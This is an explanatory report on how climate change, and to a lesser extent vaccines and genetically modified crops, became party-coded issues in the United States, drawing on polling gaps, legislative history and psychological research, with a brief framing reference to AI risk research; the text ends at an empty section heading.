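# How party conflict over climate, vaccines and genetically modified crops changed research and trust in experts, and what it implies for AI risk research

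## What it means for a risk to become a party question

Partisan coding happens when a belief about a technical risk comes to mark membership of one political party. The best-known case is climate change in the United States, where the two main parties are the Democrats (centre-left) and the Republicans (right). Whether human activity is warming the planet is a question of physics, but an American's party now predicts his or her answer fairly well. Beliefs about vaccines have moved the same way since the COVID-19 pandemic, while beliefs about genetically modified crops have not, despite decades of loud argument. AI risk research, which covers how advanced AI could cause serious harm, including loss of human control, and how to prevent it, could follow either path.

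A risk that has gone through this process is party-coded. The Cultural Cognition Project (2013), a research group around the Yale law professor Dan Kahan, wrote that positions on climate change became "badges of membership in and loyalty to opposing cultural groups". Rekker (2021), in *The nature and origins of political polarization over science*, distinguishes divergence, where opinions spread further apart, from alignment, where they line up with party or ideology. Party-coding is a matter of alignment. If half of all Democrats and half of all Republicans feared a new pesticide, the country would be evenly divided, but the pesticide would not be party-coded.

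Rekker defines his subject narrowly, as partisan alignment over the authority of science or over a scientific consensus. Partisan coding is broader, because a belief can become a sign of party loyalty before scientists have agreed on an answer. When scientists agree, as they do on the cause of warming, a gap between the parties in a poll means that one party's supporters are further from the evidence than the other's. If scientists have not agreed, the gap shows only that the belief is linked to party, not who is right. Supporters of either party can hold the mistaken belief. Rekker notes that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to believe, wrongly, that the US government spends more on defence than on health care.

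### What it is easily confused with

In an ordinary scientific dispute, specialists disagree about evidence and methods. Rekker's example is budget austerity during an economic crisis. Equally rigorous economists reached opposing conclusions, so politicians on both sides had research to cite. Opponents of climate policy had no such support among climate scientists and ended up attacking the science itself. Whether a question is party-coded is a separate matter, which depends on whether a layperson's party helps to predict their answer. Most scientific disputes never reach the public, so they don't become party-coded.

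People can also agree on the facts but want different laws. *Partisan Views* (2024), from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, reports that 92% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans think humans are at least partly responsible for any warming, while 50% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans support a higher federal petrol tax. Views on the cause cannot fully explain views on the tax, since nearly half of the Democrats who accept a human role must not have backed it. The parties were only five points apart, at 62% and 57%, on tax breaks for power companies that cut pollution from coal. An analysis of Gallup's surveys from 2000 to 2020, carried in the blog Coyote Gulch's *5 lessons from 20 years of climate surveys* (2026), notes that two Democrats may both think climate change is real but disagree about charging households that exceed a monthly energy limit. Similarly, *The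 Public's Views on Vaccines, Mandates and More* (2024), from the health policy research organisation KFF, found that confidence in childhood vaccines stayed high through the pandemic while views on school mandates shifted somewhat. However, a person who dislikes the remedy may start to doubt the problem, which psychologists call solution aversion.

A risk can also get heavy news coverage and frighten much of the public without becoming a party question, if both parties' voters worry about it equally. Genetically modified food is the standard example, with a partisan gap near zero.

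Government interference in science means that officials suppress findings, remove experts or cut funding for a line of research. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, describe how President Trump moved in his first term to weaken climate expertise throughout the federal agencies. Climate change was already a party issue by then. But officials can also suppress an awkward report on a subject about which voters have no opinion, and voters can split by party over a risk without officials interfering with the agencies that study it.

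### Politicians and voters

Coding among politicians and coding among voters need separate measures, because a risk can have one without the other.

Researchers usually measure party division among politicians by their votes. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental advocacy group, scores members of the House of Representatives on climate legislation, and Egan and Mullin plotted those scores from 2007 to 2021. The party averages were far apart in 2007 and nearly as far apart as possible by 2021. Dissent within each party also declined. More than one in six House Democrats voted against the Waxman–Markey bill, a national scheme for trading emissions permits that failed in the Senate in 2010. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which Egan and Mullin rank as the most consequential federal climate law to that point, passed on party lines. But votes show positions on policy, and a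 legislator who accepts the science may still vote no. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang also found partisan differences in how documents from Congress and think tanks cite science, which is slightly more direct evidence of belief.

Voters often take their position from party cues, the public statements and actions that show supporters where their party's politicians stand. In 2008, the polling firm Gallup used such cues to explain the partisan divide over climate change. It said that in the 1990s conservative commentators attacked the evidence for warming, Republican leaders became sceptical, and ordinary Republicans followed. If this account is right, politicians in Washington were for a time more divided over climate change than the public was.

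Voters can also split along party lines without much lead from politicians. According to Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, conservatives doubt global warming largely because of what politicians and commentators tell them, but their doubts about evolution bear no relation to how much political news they take in. Vaccines are also hard to explain with any theory that voters take their cues from politicians. *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions* (2026) points out that scepticism had become much more common among Republicans by the early 2020s even though Republican politicians had sent inconsistent messages. A party split among politicians threatens research more directly than one among voters, because legislators set budgets and can cut a programme that most voters have never heard of.

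### Measuring the gap

The standard measure of party division among voters is the partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. Pollsters can calculate it from one factual question and one question about party.

Since 2001 Gallup has asked Americans whether the rise in the Earth's temperature over the last century is due more to pollution from human activities or to natural changes. *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose human activities in 2001, a gap of 20 points. In March 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, a gap of 62. Gallup's 2013 figures were 78% and 39%, so the Republican share had fallen 13 points since 2001 while the Democratic share had risen 6. Since 2013 the two shares have changed by similar amounts in opposite directions.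 The share of all adults who blame human activities is now 64% and has never fallen below 50%, but this national figure doesn't show how far the parties have moved apart.

Suppose we know only which party people belong to, and we guess "human activities" for every Democrat and "some other answer" for every Republican. With equal numbers of each, the share of correct guesses is 50% plus half the gap between the parties. We would have been right 60% of the time in 2001, not much better than a coin toss, and 81% of the time in 2026.

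The March poll's margin of error is wider for party groups than for the whole sample. *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup* (Branch, 2026) reports that Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone, with a margin of 4 points for the whole sample. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) reports that 27% of adults identify with each party, so each party's figure comes from about 270 people. By a rough calculation, the margin on the gap between the parties is about eight points. A shift of three points from one year to the next therefore means little, but a shift of 42 points over 25 years is far larger than sampling error would explain.

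The wording of the question matters more. Motta's *Some weird things in measuring belief in human-caused climate change* discusses his experiment on how much measured belief depends on how pollsters ask about it. Real surveys vary just as much. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) draws on a survey from the same month as Gallup's, but its party gap is eight points smaller. The Resources for the Future question produces a gap less than half the size.

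| Survey | Answer that counts | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2026 | Warming due more to human activities than to natural changes | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Pew Research Center, March 2026 | Warming mostly due to human activity | 75% | 21% | 54 |
| Resources for the Future, 2024 | Humans at least partly responsible, if warming has happened | 92% | 67% | 25 |

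Gallup asks people to choose between two causes. Pew also lets them answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they are not sure, and it counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, which brings in weaker partisans. Someone who thinks that humans play a small part can easily accept the phrase "at least partly". None of the three gaps is the true one. A reader can trust how answers to one question change over time, but can safely compare two risks only where the questions match.

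### What a gap cannot show

The party's membership changed between 2001 and 2026, which could explain some of the fall from 52% to 28% in the share of Republicans who blame human activities. Suppose there were 100 Republicans in 2001, and 33 of the 52 who blamed human activities later left the party. If nobody joined or changed their mind, 19 of the remaining 67, or 28%, would blame human activities. Departures alone are unlikely to explain the whole fall, but the two percentages don't show how much of it came from changed minds and how much from such partisan sorting. To separate the two, researchers need panel data, in which the same people answer again after some years. *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions* uses such data for vaccines, from a panel that ran from 2016 to 2020.

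Subtracting one party's figure from the other's also leaves out independents. In 2025 a record 45% of adults called themselves independents, so Gallup's two party groups together cover little more than half of adults. The subtraction hides differences within each party too. About four in ten Republicans under 30 told Pew Research Center that warming is mostly due to human activity, compared with 8% of Republicans aged 65 and over.

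Sincerity is harder to judge, because respondents may know the right answer and give their party's instead, or may have no idea and pick whatever flatters their side. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), by Ariel Malka and Mark Adelman, reviews experiments that tested for this by rewarding correct answers. In one by John Bullock and colleagues, the average gap between the parties' supporters on factual questions fell from 11.8% of the answer scale to 5.3% when correct answers earned entries in a prize draw. In a follow-up, it fell from 14.5% to 5.8% when correct answers earned money, and to 2.8% when "don't know" did too. However, the researchers placed every "don't know" at the midpoint between the parties, which by itself shrinks the gap.

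On those numbers, more than half of a partisan gap might reflect party loyalty rather than belief. Malka and Adelman think this inference is too quick, because most of the questions were ones the parties scarcely fight over. On the issues they do fight over, payment narrows the gap far less and sometimes not at all. An earlier review, *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, concludes by contrast that the gaps often do not come from sincere, considered belief, though it is difficult to establish what they do come from. More recently, Dolan (2025) reports a study in which the political scientist Matthew Graham found that, at least on the economy, Democrats and Republicans may well have meant what they told pollsters after Trump's return to office. How much of the 62-point climate gap is sincere remains unknown.

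This uncertainty matters less for deciding whether a risk is party-coded than for predicting behaviour. A person who gives the party's answer only out of loyalty is still using the belief to show which side they are on, which is enough to make the risk party-coded. But someone who privately trusts a vaccine may criticise it to a pollster and still take it. Malka and Adelman doubt that private knowledge has much effect on votes, because people who lose one convenient belief readily find another to justify the same allegiance.

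Finally, a party gap on one question cannot show that the risk is special. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025), in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, argue that many Americans have polarised across whole domains of policy rather than issue by issue. A 15-point gap on a new technology might be no larger than the gap on any question about regulation, so it needs to be compared with the gaps on other questions in the same survey.

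### The American setting

Rekker (2025) observes in *A four-level model of political polarization over science* that most studies of the subject concern the United States. With two large parties, the divide can be measured as the difference between them, and Gallup has 25 years of answers to the same question. The divide is harder to measure in countries with many parties. Rekker's own survey of 5,306 people in ten European countries found two separate divides. Right-wing respondents trusted science as a whole less than left-wing ones did, while voters of populist parties distrusted institutions and elites in general, and their doubts about science followed from that. American findings may therefore apply poorly elsewhere, and much of what follows depends on American institutions that readers in other countries may not know.

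Congress controls federal spending. The president proposes a budget each year, but agencies receive their annual funds only after the House of Representatives and the Senate pass appropriations bills and the president signs them. The bills set each agency's budget and can bar it from spending money on specific purposes. If Congress has not passed them by 1 October, when the financial year starts, it either extends the old funding temporarily or lets parts of the government shut down. An agency normally chooses which research projects to fund, with outside scientists reviewing the applications.

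The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research, mostly at universities and hospitals, and had a budget of about $47 billion in 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF), with about $9 billion, supports basic research in most other fields, including computer science. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also funds some research, but its main work is to track disease and issue public health advice, including the recommended vaccine schedule. The NIH and the CDC are both part of the Department of Health and Human Services, led by a secretary whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

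An expert advisory committee is a panel of outside specialists whom an agency consults before it decides. The agency can usually reject the advice, but some committees have more influence. Recommendations from the CDC's vaccine committee, for example, help determine which vaccines insurers must cover. Officials commonly choose the members, so a new administration can shift a committee's outlook without changing the law. The 19th (2025), a news organisation, reported that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whom it describes as an anti-vaccine activist, had revamped a key panel that helps decide vaccine policy. Control of these appointments and budgets changes hands often. According to Gallup, the president's party lost the presidency or a chamber of Congress in each of the six federal elections up to 2024.

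## How climate change became a party question

In 1970 the Senate voted unanimously to strengthen the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, and only one House member voted against it. Congress extended the law in 1990 to curb acid rain and other air pollution, with 89 votes in favour in the Senate and a House vote of 401 to 25. Two of the Republicans who voted yes later led the opposition to climate policy. Mitch McConnell became the party's Senate leader and promised to block limits on carbon pollution. James Inhofe, who had co-sponsored the 1990 bill, carried a snowball onto the Senate floor in 2015 to cast doubt on global warming. Guber (2017) recounts both men's stories in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, but warns against nostalgia because support for environmental protection was always broad but weak. Sociologists who studied House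 votes in the mid-1970s had already found that Democrats supported environmental laws more than Republicans did, even after accounting for the districts they represented.

### From Hansen to Kyoto

Climate change became national news on 23 June 1988, when James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a Senate committee he was 99% sure that the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. That August, George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect" and to call an international conference on the environment. In office he was more cautious, and his negotiators kept binding limits on emissions out of the United Nations climate convention. But he signed the convention at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, and the Senate approved it that October without a roll call.

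*The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) describes a coordinated movement of conservative foundations, think tanks and politicians that formed in the early 1990s in response to the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, which its members saw as a threat to free markets. The 1992 election also tied the issue to Al Gore, the Democratic candidate for vice president, a senator who had just published a bestseller on the environment. President Bush mocked him as "Ozone Man". After Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994, the new leaders attacked the work of mainstream climate scientists and promoted the claims of a few critics, according to McCright and Dunlap. From about this point the parties' leaders were divided over the science as well as the policy.

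The Senate did not split by party in its most famous climate vote of the 1990s. In July 1997 it voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any treaty that would require rich countries to limit emissions without requiring developing countries to do so over the same period, or that would seriously harm the US economy. That December, governments meeting in Kyoto agreed on a treaty with binding limits for industrialised countries only. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. Senators could have voted for the Byrd–Hagel resolution because they doubted the science, or because they accepted it and wanted China to cut emissions too, so the vote is weak evidence of what either party believed.

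### From McCain–Lieberman to the Tea Party

After Kyoto, climate change drew less political attention. Many fossil fuel companies, though not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking climate science, and the 2000 presidential candidates barely discussed the issue. George W. Bush promised during that campaign to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, but he dropped the promise in March 2001 and rejected the Kyoto treaty. In 2002 the consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to stress scientific uncertainty.

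Some Republicans were still trying to pass a climate law. John McCain, a Republican from Arizona, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat from Connecticut, proposed a national cap on emissions, with tradable permits for companies. The Senate rejected their bill by 55 votes to 43 in October 2003 and a later version by 60 to 38 in 2005. Most senators were by then voting with their party on climate, though six Republicans supported the 2003 bill and ten Democrats opposed it.

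Gore returned to prominence in 2006 with the film *An Inconvenient Truth*, and the following year he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the UN's climate science panel. Yet in 2008 both parties' presidential candidates, McCain and Barack Obama, supported a cap-and-trade scheme. The House passed one, the Waxman–Markey bill, on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it, so it would have failed without those eight votes. The Senate never voted on it.

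Opposition had meanwhile grown outside Congress. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) describes how Americans for Prosperity and similar organisations turned the anger of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, against the bill. The industrialists Charles and David Koch backed Americans for Prosperity. Some Republicans who had supported climate action soon lost primaries, the elections in which a party's voters choose its candidates. Bob Inglis of South Carolina, who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his in June 2010 by about 71% to 29%. Mike Castle of Delaware, one of the eight, lost a Senate primary that September.

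These defeats were weaker evidence than they looked. Both men had also voted for the 2008 bank bailout, which Tea Party supporters detested. Five of the eight kept their House seats in 2010, and another, Mark Kirk of Illinois, won a Senate seat after disowning his climate vote. But politicians seem to have concluded that climate change was a dangerous subject. When Mitt Romney, the party's eventual 2012 presidential candidate, said in 2011 that he accepted the basic science, he was warned of "political suicide". Within months he said that nobody knew the cause of climate change. The 2016 Republican platform called climate change "the triumph of extremism over common sense". By then, according to a count by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, 182 members of Congress, all Republicans, denied global warming or questioned the human role in it.

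### When voters followed

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats still largely agreed about global warming in 1997, several years after the conservative campaign began. The table shows the share of each party who told Gallup that its effects had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from Dunlap and colleagues, and those for 2026 come from Gallup.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap (points) |
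|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 12 |
| 2004 | 42% | 57% | 15 |
| 2007 | 46% | 70% | 24 |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |

In 1997, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who believed that warming had begun was four points, too small to distinguish from sampling error. Over the next ten years it grew to 24 points, almost entirely because more Democrats came to believe it. The only sharp change among Republicans came between 2007 and 2010, when the share who believed it fell by 17 points. Some of that fall was temporary, and Democrats also became more doubtful for a while after 2008, so the recession may have played a part. From 1997 to 2026 the gap widened by 50 points, with Democrats accounting for 30 and Republicans for 20. Republicans account for more of the change in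 beliefs about the cause of warming, and their belief in a human cause was already slipping between 2003 and 2006.

Republicans distrusted news coverage of global warming before many of them rejected the finding that it was happening. In 1997 they were 10 points more likely than Democrats to say that the news exaggerated the seriousness of global warming. By 2004 the gap was 38 points, more than twice the gap on whether warming had begun. In 2026, 71% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats said the news exaggerated its seriousness.

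### Organised doubt

The best-known explanation is organised doubt, meaning funded campaigns to make settled findings look uncertain. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway followed a few prominent physicists who had disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain and the ozone layer before they turned to warming. Oreskes and Conway thought hostility to regulation motivated these men more than money did. The sociologist Robert Brulle estimated that 91 organisations opposed to climate action had a combined income of a little over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. Most of them also worked on other subjects, so nobody knows how much of this they spent on climate. The literature review *Climate Change Denial Skepticism* traces organised denial to conservative organisations and the energy industry in the mid-20th century.

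McCright and Dunlap explain how such a campaign could reach the public. Think tanks supplied scientists who disagreed with the consensus, and reporters quoted them because fairness seemed to require presenting both sides. As a result, a few critics got far more attention than their standing among scientists justified. American newspapers were more likely than those in other developed countries to present climate science as uncertain.

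This account explains well where Republican politicians got their arguments, but only partly explains when voters divided by party. The campaign had been running for several years by 1997, when Republican and Democratic voters still hardly differed, and much of the industry had withdrawn from it by the early 2000s, when the gap began to grow. The timing fits better after Obama's election in 2008. Dunlap and colleagues describe a surge in organised denial from then on, and Republican belief in warming fell sharply over the next two years. The tobacco industry also disputed the link between smoking and cancer for decades without turning it into a party question.

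### Party cues

The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula looked for signs of the doubt campaign in more than 8,000 newspaper, broadcast and cable stories. They reported in 2018 that coverage had become more partisan as the issue grew in importance, but that Democratic politicians appeared more often than Republicans and sent a clearer message. Stecula and Merkley (2019), in *Framing Climate Change*, then combined computer and human coding of stories from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and the Associated Press from 1988 to 2014. The stories came to put less emphasis on scientific uncertainty and the economic cost of cutting emissions, and more on the benefits of acting, even as Republicans became more doubtful about climate change.

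In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) used nearly 200 polls to build an index of climate scepticism, annually from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They compared it with several possible influences, measured by automated analysis of news stories. Scepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with statements by party politicians, especially Democrats. To test whether such cues caused scepticism, they also ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans recruited online. They concluded that many Republicans had reacted against a message because Democrats were delivering it.

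If the study is right, Gore's film may have hardened opposition as well as winning people over. But the historical part of the study shows only a correlation. Democrats talk most about climate change when a bill is before Congress, which is also when industry lobbies hardest and conservative broadcasters attack the bill. All of these happened at once in 2009, and an index of national opinion cannot easily separate their effects. The experiment avoids this problem, but reading one message in an online survey is not much like hearing the same politicians for twenty years.

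The choice of news outlets matters too. Clark, in *Study Reveals Increasing Polarization in Climate Change Coverage*, reports research from the University of California San Diego which found that climate coverage rose by 299% from 2011 to 2022 in leading national newspapers, but far more slowly in smaller outlets in the middle of the country. Many Republicans therefore read different stories from those in the 2019 study, although local papers reprint a lot from the Associated Press.

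George Marshall, who founded the charity Climate Outreach, answered Merkley and Stecula in Breakthrough Journal's *Debate*. He agreed that oil companies and libertarian think tanks may not have created denial alone, but said they had filled a vacuum with ready-made arguments. He added that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist full of caveats, so counting messages understates the doubters' influence. Merkley and Stecula had claimed that there is little evidence that the campaign reached the public directly. It could still have worked indirectly, by persuading or frightening Republican politicians whose supporters then followed them. Tesler's national survey experiment supported that last step, suggesting that Americans would be less sceptical if more Republicans in Congress believed in human-caused warming.

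Party cues explain why voters split late and why Democrats moved as much as Republicans did, but not why politicians divided in the first place. Part of the reason may be economic, since Egan and Mullin point out that Republican voters are concentrated in places and jobs that depend on carbon-intensive industry.

### A finding tied to its remedies

Other scholars put some of the blame on scientists and campaigners. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that research on a complicated problem gives every side some facts that suit its values, so more research can prolong a dispute over values. In a 2010 essay, he wrote that advocates had spent twenty years presenting the evidence for warming together with international regulation and redistribution, which most Democrats like and most Republicans hate. Roger Pielke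 Jr., a political scientist, criticized scientists who present their own policy preferences as if the science required them in *The Honest Broker* (2007).

The history gives this account some support. Even McCright and Dunlap, who blame organised doubt, date the conservative mobilisation to a summit that threatened international regulation. Solution aversion may have added to the doubt among people who dislike regulation.

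Yet Republicans had recently accepted remedies of the same kind. In 1988, under Ronald Reagan, the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. The 1990 acid rain law that McConnell and Inhofe supported created a cap-and-trade scheme for sulphur dioxide. McCain proposed the same method for carbon dioxide and most of his party later denounced it, so the type of remedy cannot be the whole explanation, though limits on carbon reach much further into the economy than limits on refrigerants or sulphur. Sarewitz and Pielke offered arguments and examples rather than measurements, and nobody has shown how much Republican doubt would have grown if scientists had kept quiet about policy.

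The three accounts are more compatible than their authors' disputes suggest. Fear of regulation gave conservatives a reason to organise, and their organisations' arguments and pressure helped turn Republican politicians against climate action. Voters divided later, when the issue became prominent and politicians signalled which side to take. The least certain part is how much Democratic and Republican cues each influenced voters, because the two usually arrived together. The division over climate was also part of a wider change. Guber notes that moderate Republicans and conservative Southern Democrats had largely disappeared from Congress by the 1990s, and that the parties came to disagree on nearly everything.

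### Where the parties are closer

In the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, people on the left were more likely than people on the right to call climate change a major threat, according to a 2015 Pew survey that Guber cites. Australia's divide is one of the deepest. But Tesler found that the United States is the only country where interest in politics significantly predicts both conservatives' doubt and liberals' belief. That is what one would expect if conservatives and liberals who follow politics were hearing opposite messages from their own sides.

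In Britain, leaders of both main parties supported action on climate change for years. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, warned the UN about global warming in 1989, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act of 2008 with almost no votes against. Labour politicians called for action as loudly as American Democrats did, without a comparable backlash among Conservative voters. Messages from the opposing party may therefore repel people mainly when their own party's leaders are silent or hostile. Guber describes this consensus weakening after 2010, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act.

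### The position in 2026

The American divide shows little sign of closing. In a March survey of 3,524 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little about climate change. Answers to this question partly reflect what people think of the current president, but the gap has been at least 51 points under both Trump and Biden since Pew first asked it in 2018. The parties are nearly as far apart on harm, with 68% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans saying climate change is hurting Americans a great deal or quite a bit.

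Outright denial is less common than these gaps might suggest. Only 12% of adults said there was no solid evidence of warming, while 22% blamed natural patterns and 17% were unsure, according to the National Center for Science Education's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 90% of Democrats with graduate degrees blamed human activity, compared with 63% of Democrats who had not gone beyond high school. Among Republicans, the figure was about 20% at every level of education.

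Republicans are less united about climate policy. Among those under 30, 48% said the government was doing too little, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over. Pew Research Center found similar age differences in earlier surveys. Overall, 54% of Republicans supported US participation in international efforts on climate change while a Republican administration was withdrawing from international climate agreements.

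## Why people adopt their party's view of a technical fact

Politicians' statements about climate change reach voters through the news, but that alone doesn't explain why voters believe them. At a workshop summarized in the National Research Council's *Public Engagement on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2015), Dietram Scheufele, who studies science communication, said that more knowledge of an issue does not lead to greater support for particular findings and may even reduce it. He was objecting to the knowledge-deficit model, which holds that people reject a finding because they know too little about it. Scientists have often assumed this model, which implies that Democrats and Republicans should agree more as they learn more. David Goldston of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warned the same workshop against going too far and treating facts as irrelevant.

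Researchers have also suggested that people may adopt their party's view to protect their place in a group, because they dislike the remedy that comes with a finding, or because they trust different experts.

### Protecting one's place in the group

Identity-protective cognition means judging evidence in the way that keeps a person in good standing with their group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) explain in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* why this might serve a person's interests. One voter's opinion about warming has practically no effect on the climate, but it can strongly affect how friends and colleagues treat that voter. Kahan and colleagues imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries aloud about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Both risk being shunned at work, so both are better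 off believing what the people around them believe. People unconsciously look for evidence that supports their own side and find fault with the rest, and those who know some science and are good with numbers should be better at both. The theory therefore predicts that knowledge will drive opposing groups further apart.

Kahan and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,540 US adults, who rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, answered basic science questions and solved 14 mathematical problems. They grouped respondents by cultural outlook instead of party. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept social ranks and dislike interference with business, rated the risk 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and collective action, rated it 7.4. As science and maths scores rose, concern rose among the egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of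 0.08) and fell among the hierarchical individualists (a correlation of −0.12). The gap between the two groups' views on nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

These correlations are tiny. Squaring them shows that knowledge accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in concern among egalitarian communitarians and 1.4% among hierarchical individualists. The gap of more than four points between the groups is a far larger result. The study is good evidence against the knowledge-deficit model, which predicts that the gap will shrink as knowledge grows. It is much weaker evidence for identity-protective cognition. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

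In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (2017), Drummond and Fischhoff tested whether the pattern held beyond climate change, using 2006 and 2010 data from the General Social Survey, a large national survey. For each of six subjects, they tested whether political conservatism predicted people's answers, and whether it did so more strongly among people with more education or scientific knowledge. The table shows which effects were significant at the 1% level.

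| Subject | Political divide | Wider with general education | Wider with science courses | Wider with science literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Big Bang | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human evolution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | No | No | No | No |
| Genetically modified food | No | No | No | No |

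More education went with greater disagreement between left and right only on subjects that already divided them. The Cultural Cognition Project found that Americans who understood science better saw slightly less risk in genetically modified food, whether they were on the left or the right. So learning more science does not divide people when their group has no position to defend.

Drummond and Fischhoff note that more than one explanation fits this pattern. Educated people may be better at defending their side, may be overconfident, or may be more likely to know which side their party has taken. The climate result is the weakest of the six because it rests on only 141 respondents, who were told to assume that climate change was happening. The pattern also doesn't hold for every political subject. *Understanding factual belief polarization* reports that better-educated people were further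 apart in their factual beliefs about climate change but not about immigration, even though immigration also involves group loyalties.

Surveys cannot show whether people bend evidence to suit their side, so Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic ran an experiment, published in 2017 as *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave about 1,100 Americans a small table of invented results that was easy to misread. In an example of the task from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The cities with gun control did better, because crime rose in 75% of them and in 84% of the others. A reader who compared only 223 with 107 would conclude the opposite.

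The researchers told some participants that such numbers were the results of a gun law, and told others that they were the results of a skin cream for rashes. They swapped the column labels for half of each group, so that the correct answer favoured the law or cream in one half and counted against it in the other. People who were good with numbers did better than others on the skin cream question, whichever answer was correct. On the gun law question, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the political gap was wider among them than among people who were bad with numbers.

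The result became well known but has not held up. Early attempts to repeat it failed. Kahan objected in a 2017 email, printed in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that one of them had used a different design and a sample that differed in size and in its range of ability and ideology. His objection was fair, but later studies are harder to dismiss. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which set its method in advance, did not find the pattern either. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, then tested a large probability sample of Americans on five contentious issues and found that people who were better with numbers read the tables more accurately whether or not the answer suited them.

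Stagnaro and colleagues confirmed part of the theory. Participants of all abilities were more accurate when the correct answer fitted their politics, even after the researchers accounted for participants' prior beliefs. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* likewise found that people judged climate studies in line with their existing attitudes, but was inconclusive about whether numerical skill changed this. People therefore seem to read data with a political bias, but the claim that made the theory famous, that clever people are the most biased, is probably false.

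### Disliking the remedy

Someone who thinks a carbon tax would ruin the economy, and who keeps hearing that global warming makes one necessary, can avoid concluding that the tax is needed by doubting the warming. This is called solution aversion, and it is bad logic, because an unpleasant response to a forecast doesn't make the forecast less likely.

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, gave Republicans and Democrats a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then asked them to evaluate either regulation, such as a carbon tax, or a free-market approach, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about the free-market approach. The choice of policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

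Campbell and Kay expected liberals to do the same when they disliked the remedy, so they ran a parallel test about violent home break-ins. Some participants read that the remedy was looser gun laws, and others read that it was tighter ones. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser laws. This result makes it hard to attribute the climate finding to a special hostility to science among conservatives.

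The experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014). If half of the largest sample were Republicans, about 47 of them would have read each version of the climate text. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the 33-point difference would then be nearly 20 points. The effect is probably real, but it could be half as large as reported, and the researchers called for larger samples.

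It's also unclear why the Republicans in the experiment responded as they did. Some may have rejected the forecast to object to the tax, without holding any firm view about temperature. Others may have guessed from the carbon tax who had written the text, and trusted it less as a result. The theory also doesn't explain why people dislike a remedy, or why Republicans turned against tradable permits after accepting them for acid rain. Politicians evidently influence which remedies their supporters find threatening.

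### Trusting different experts

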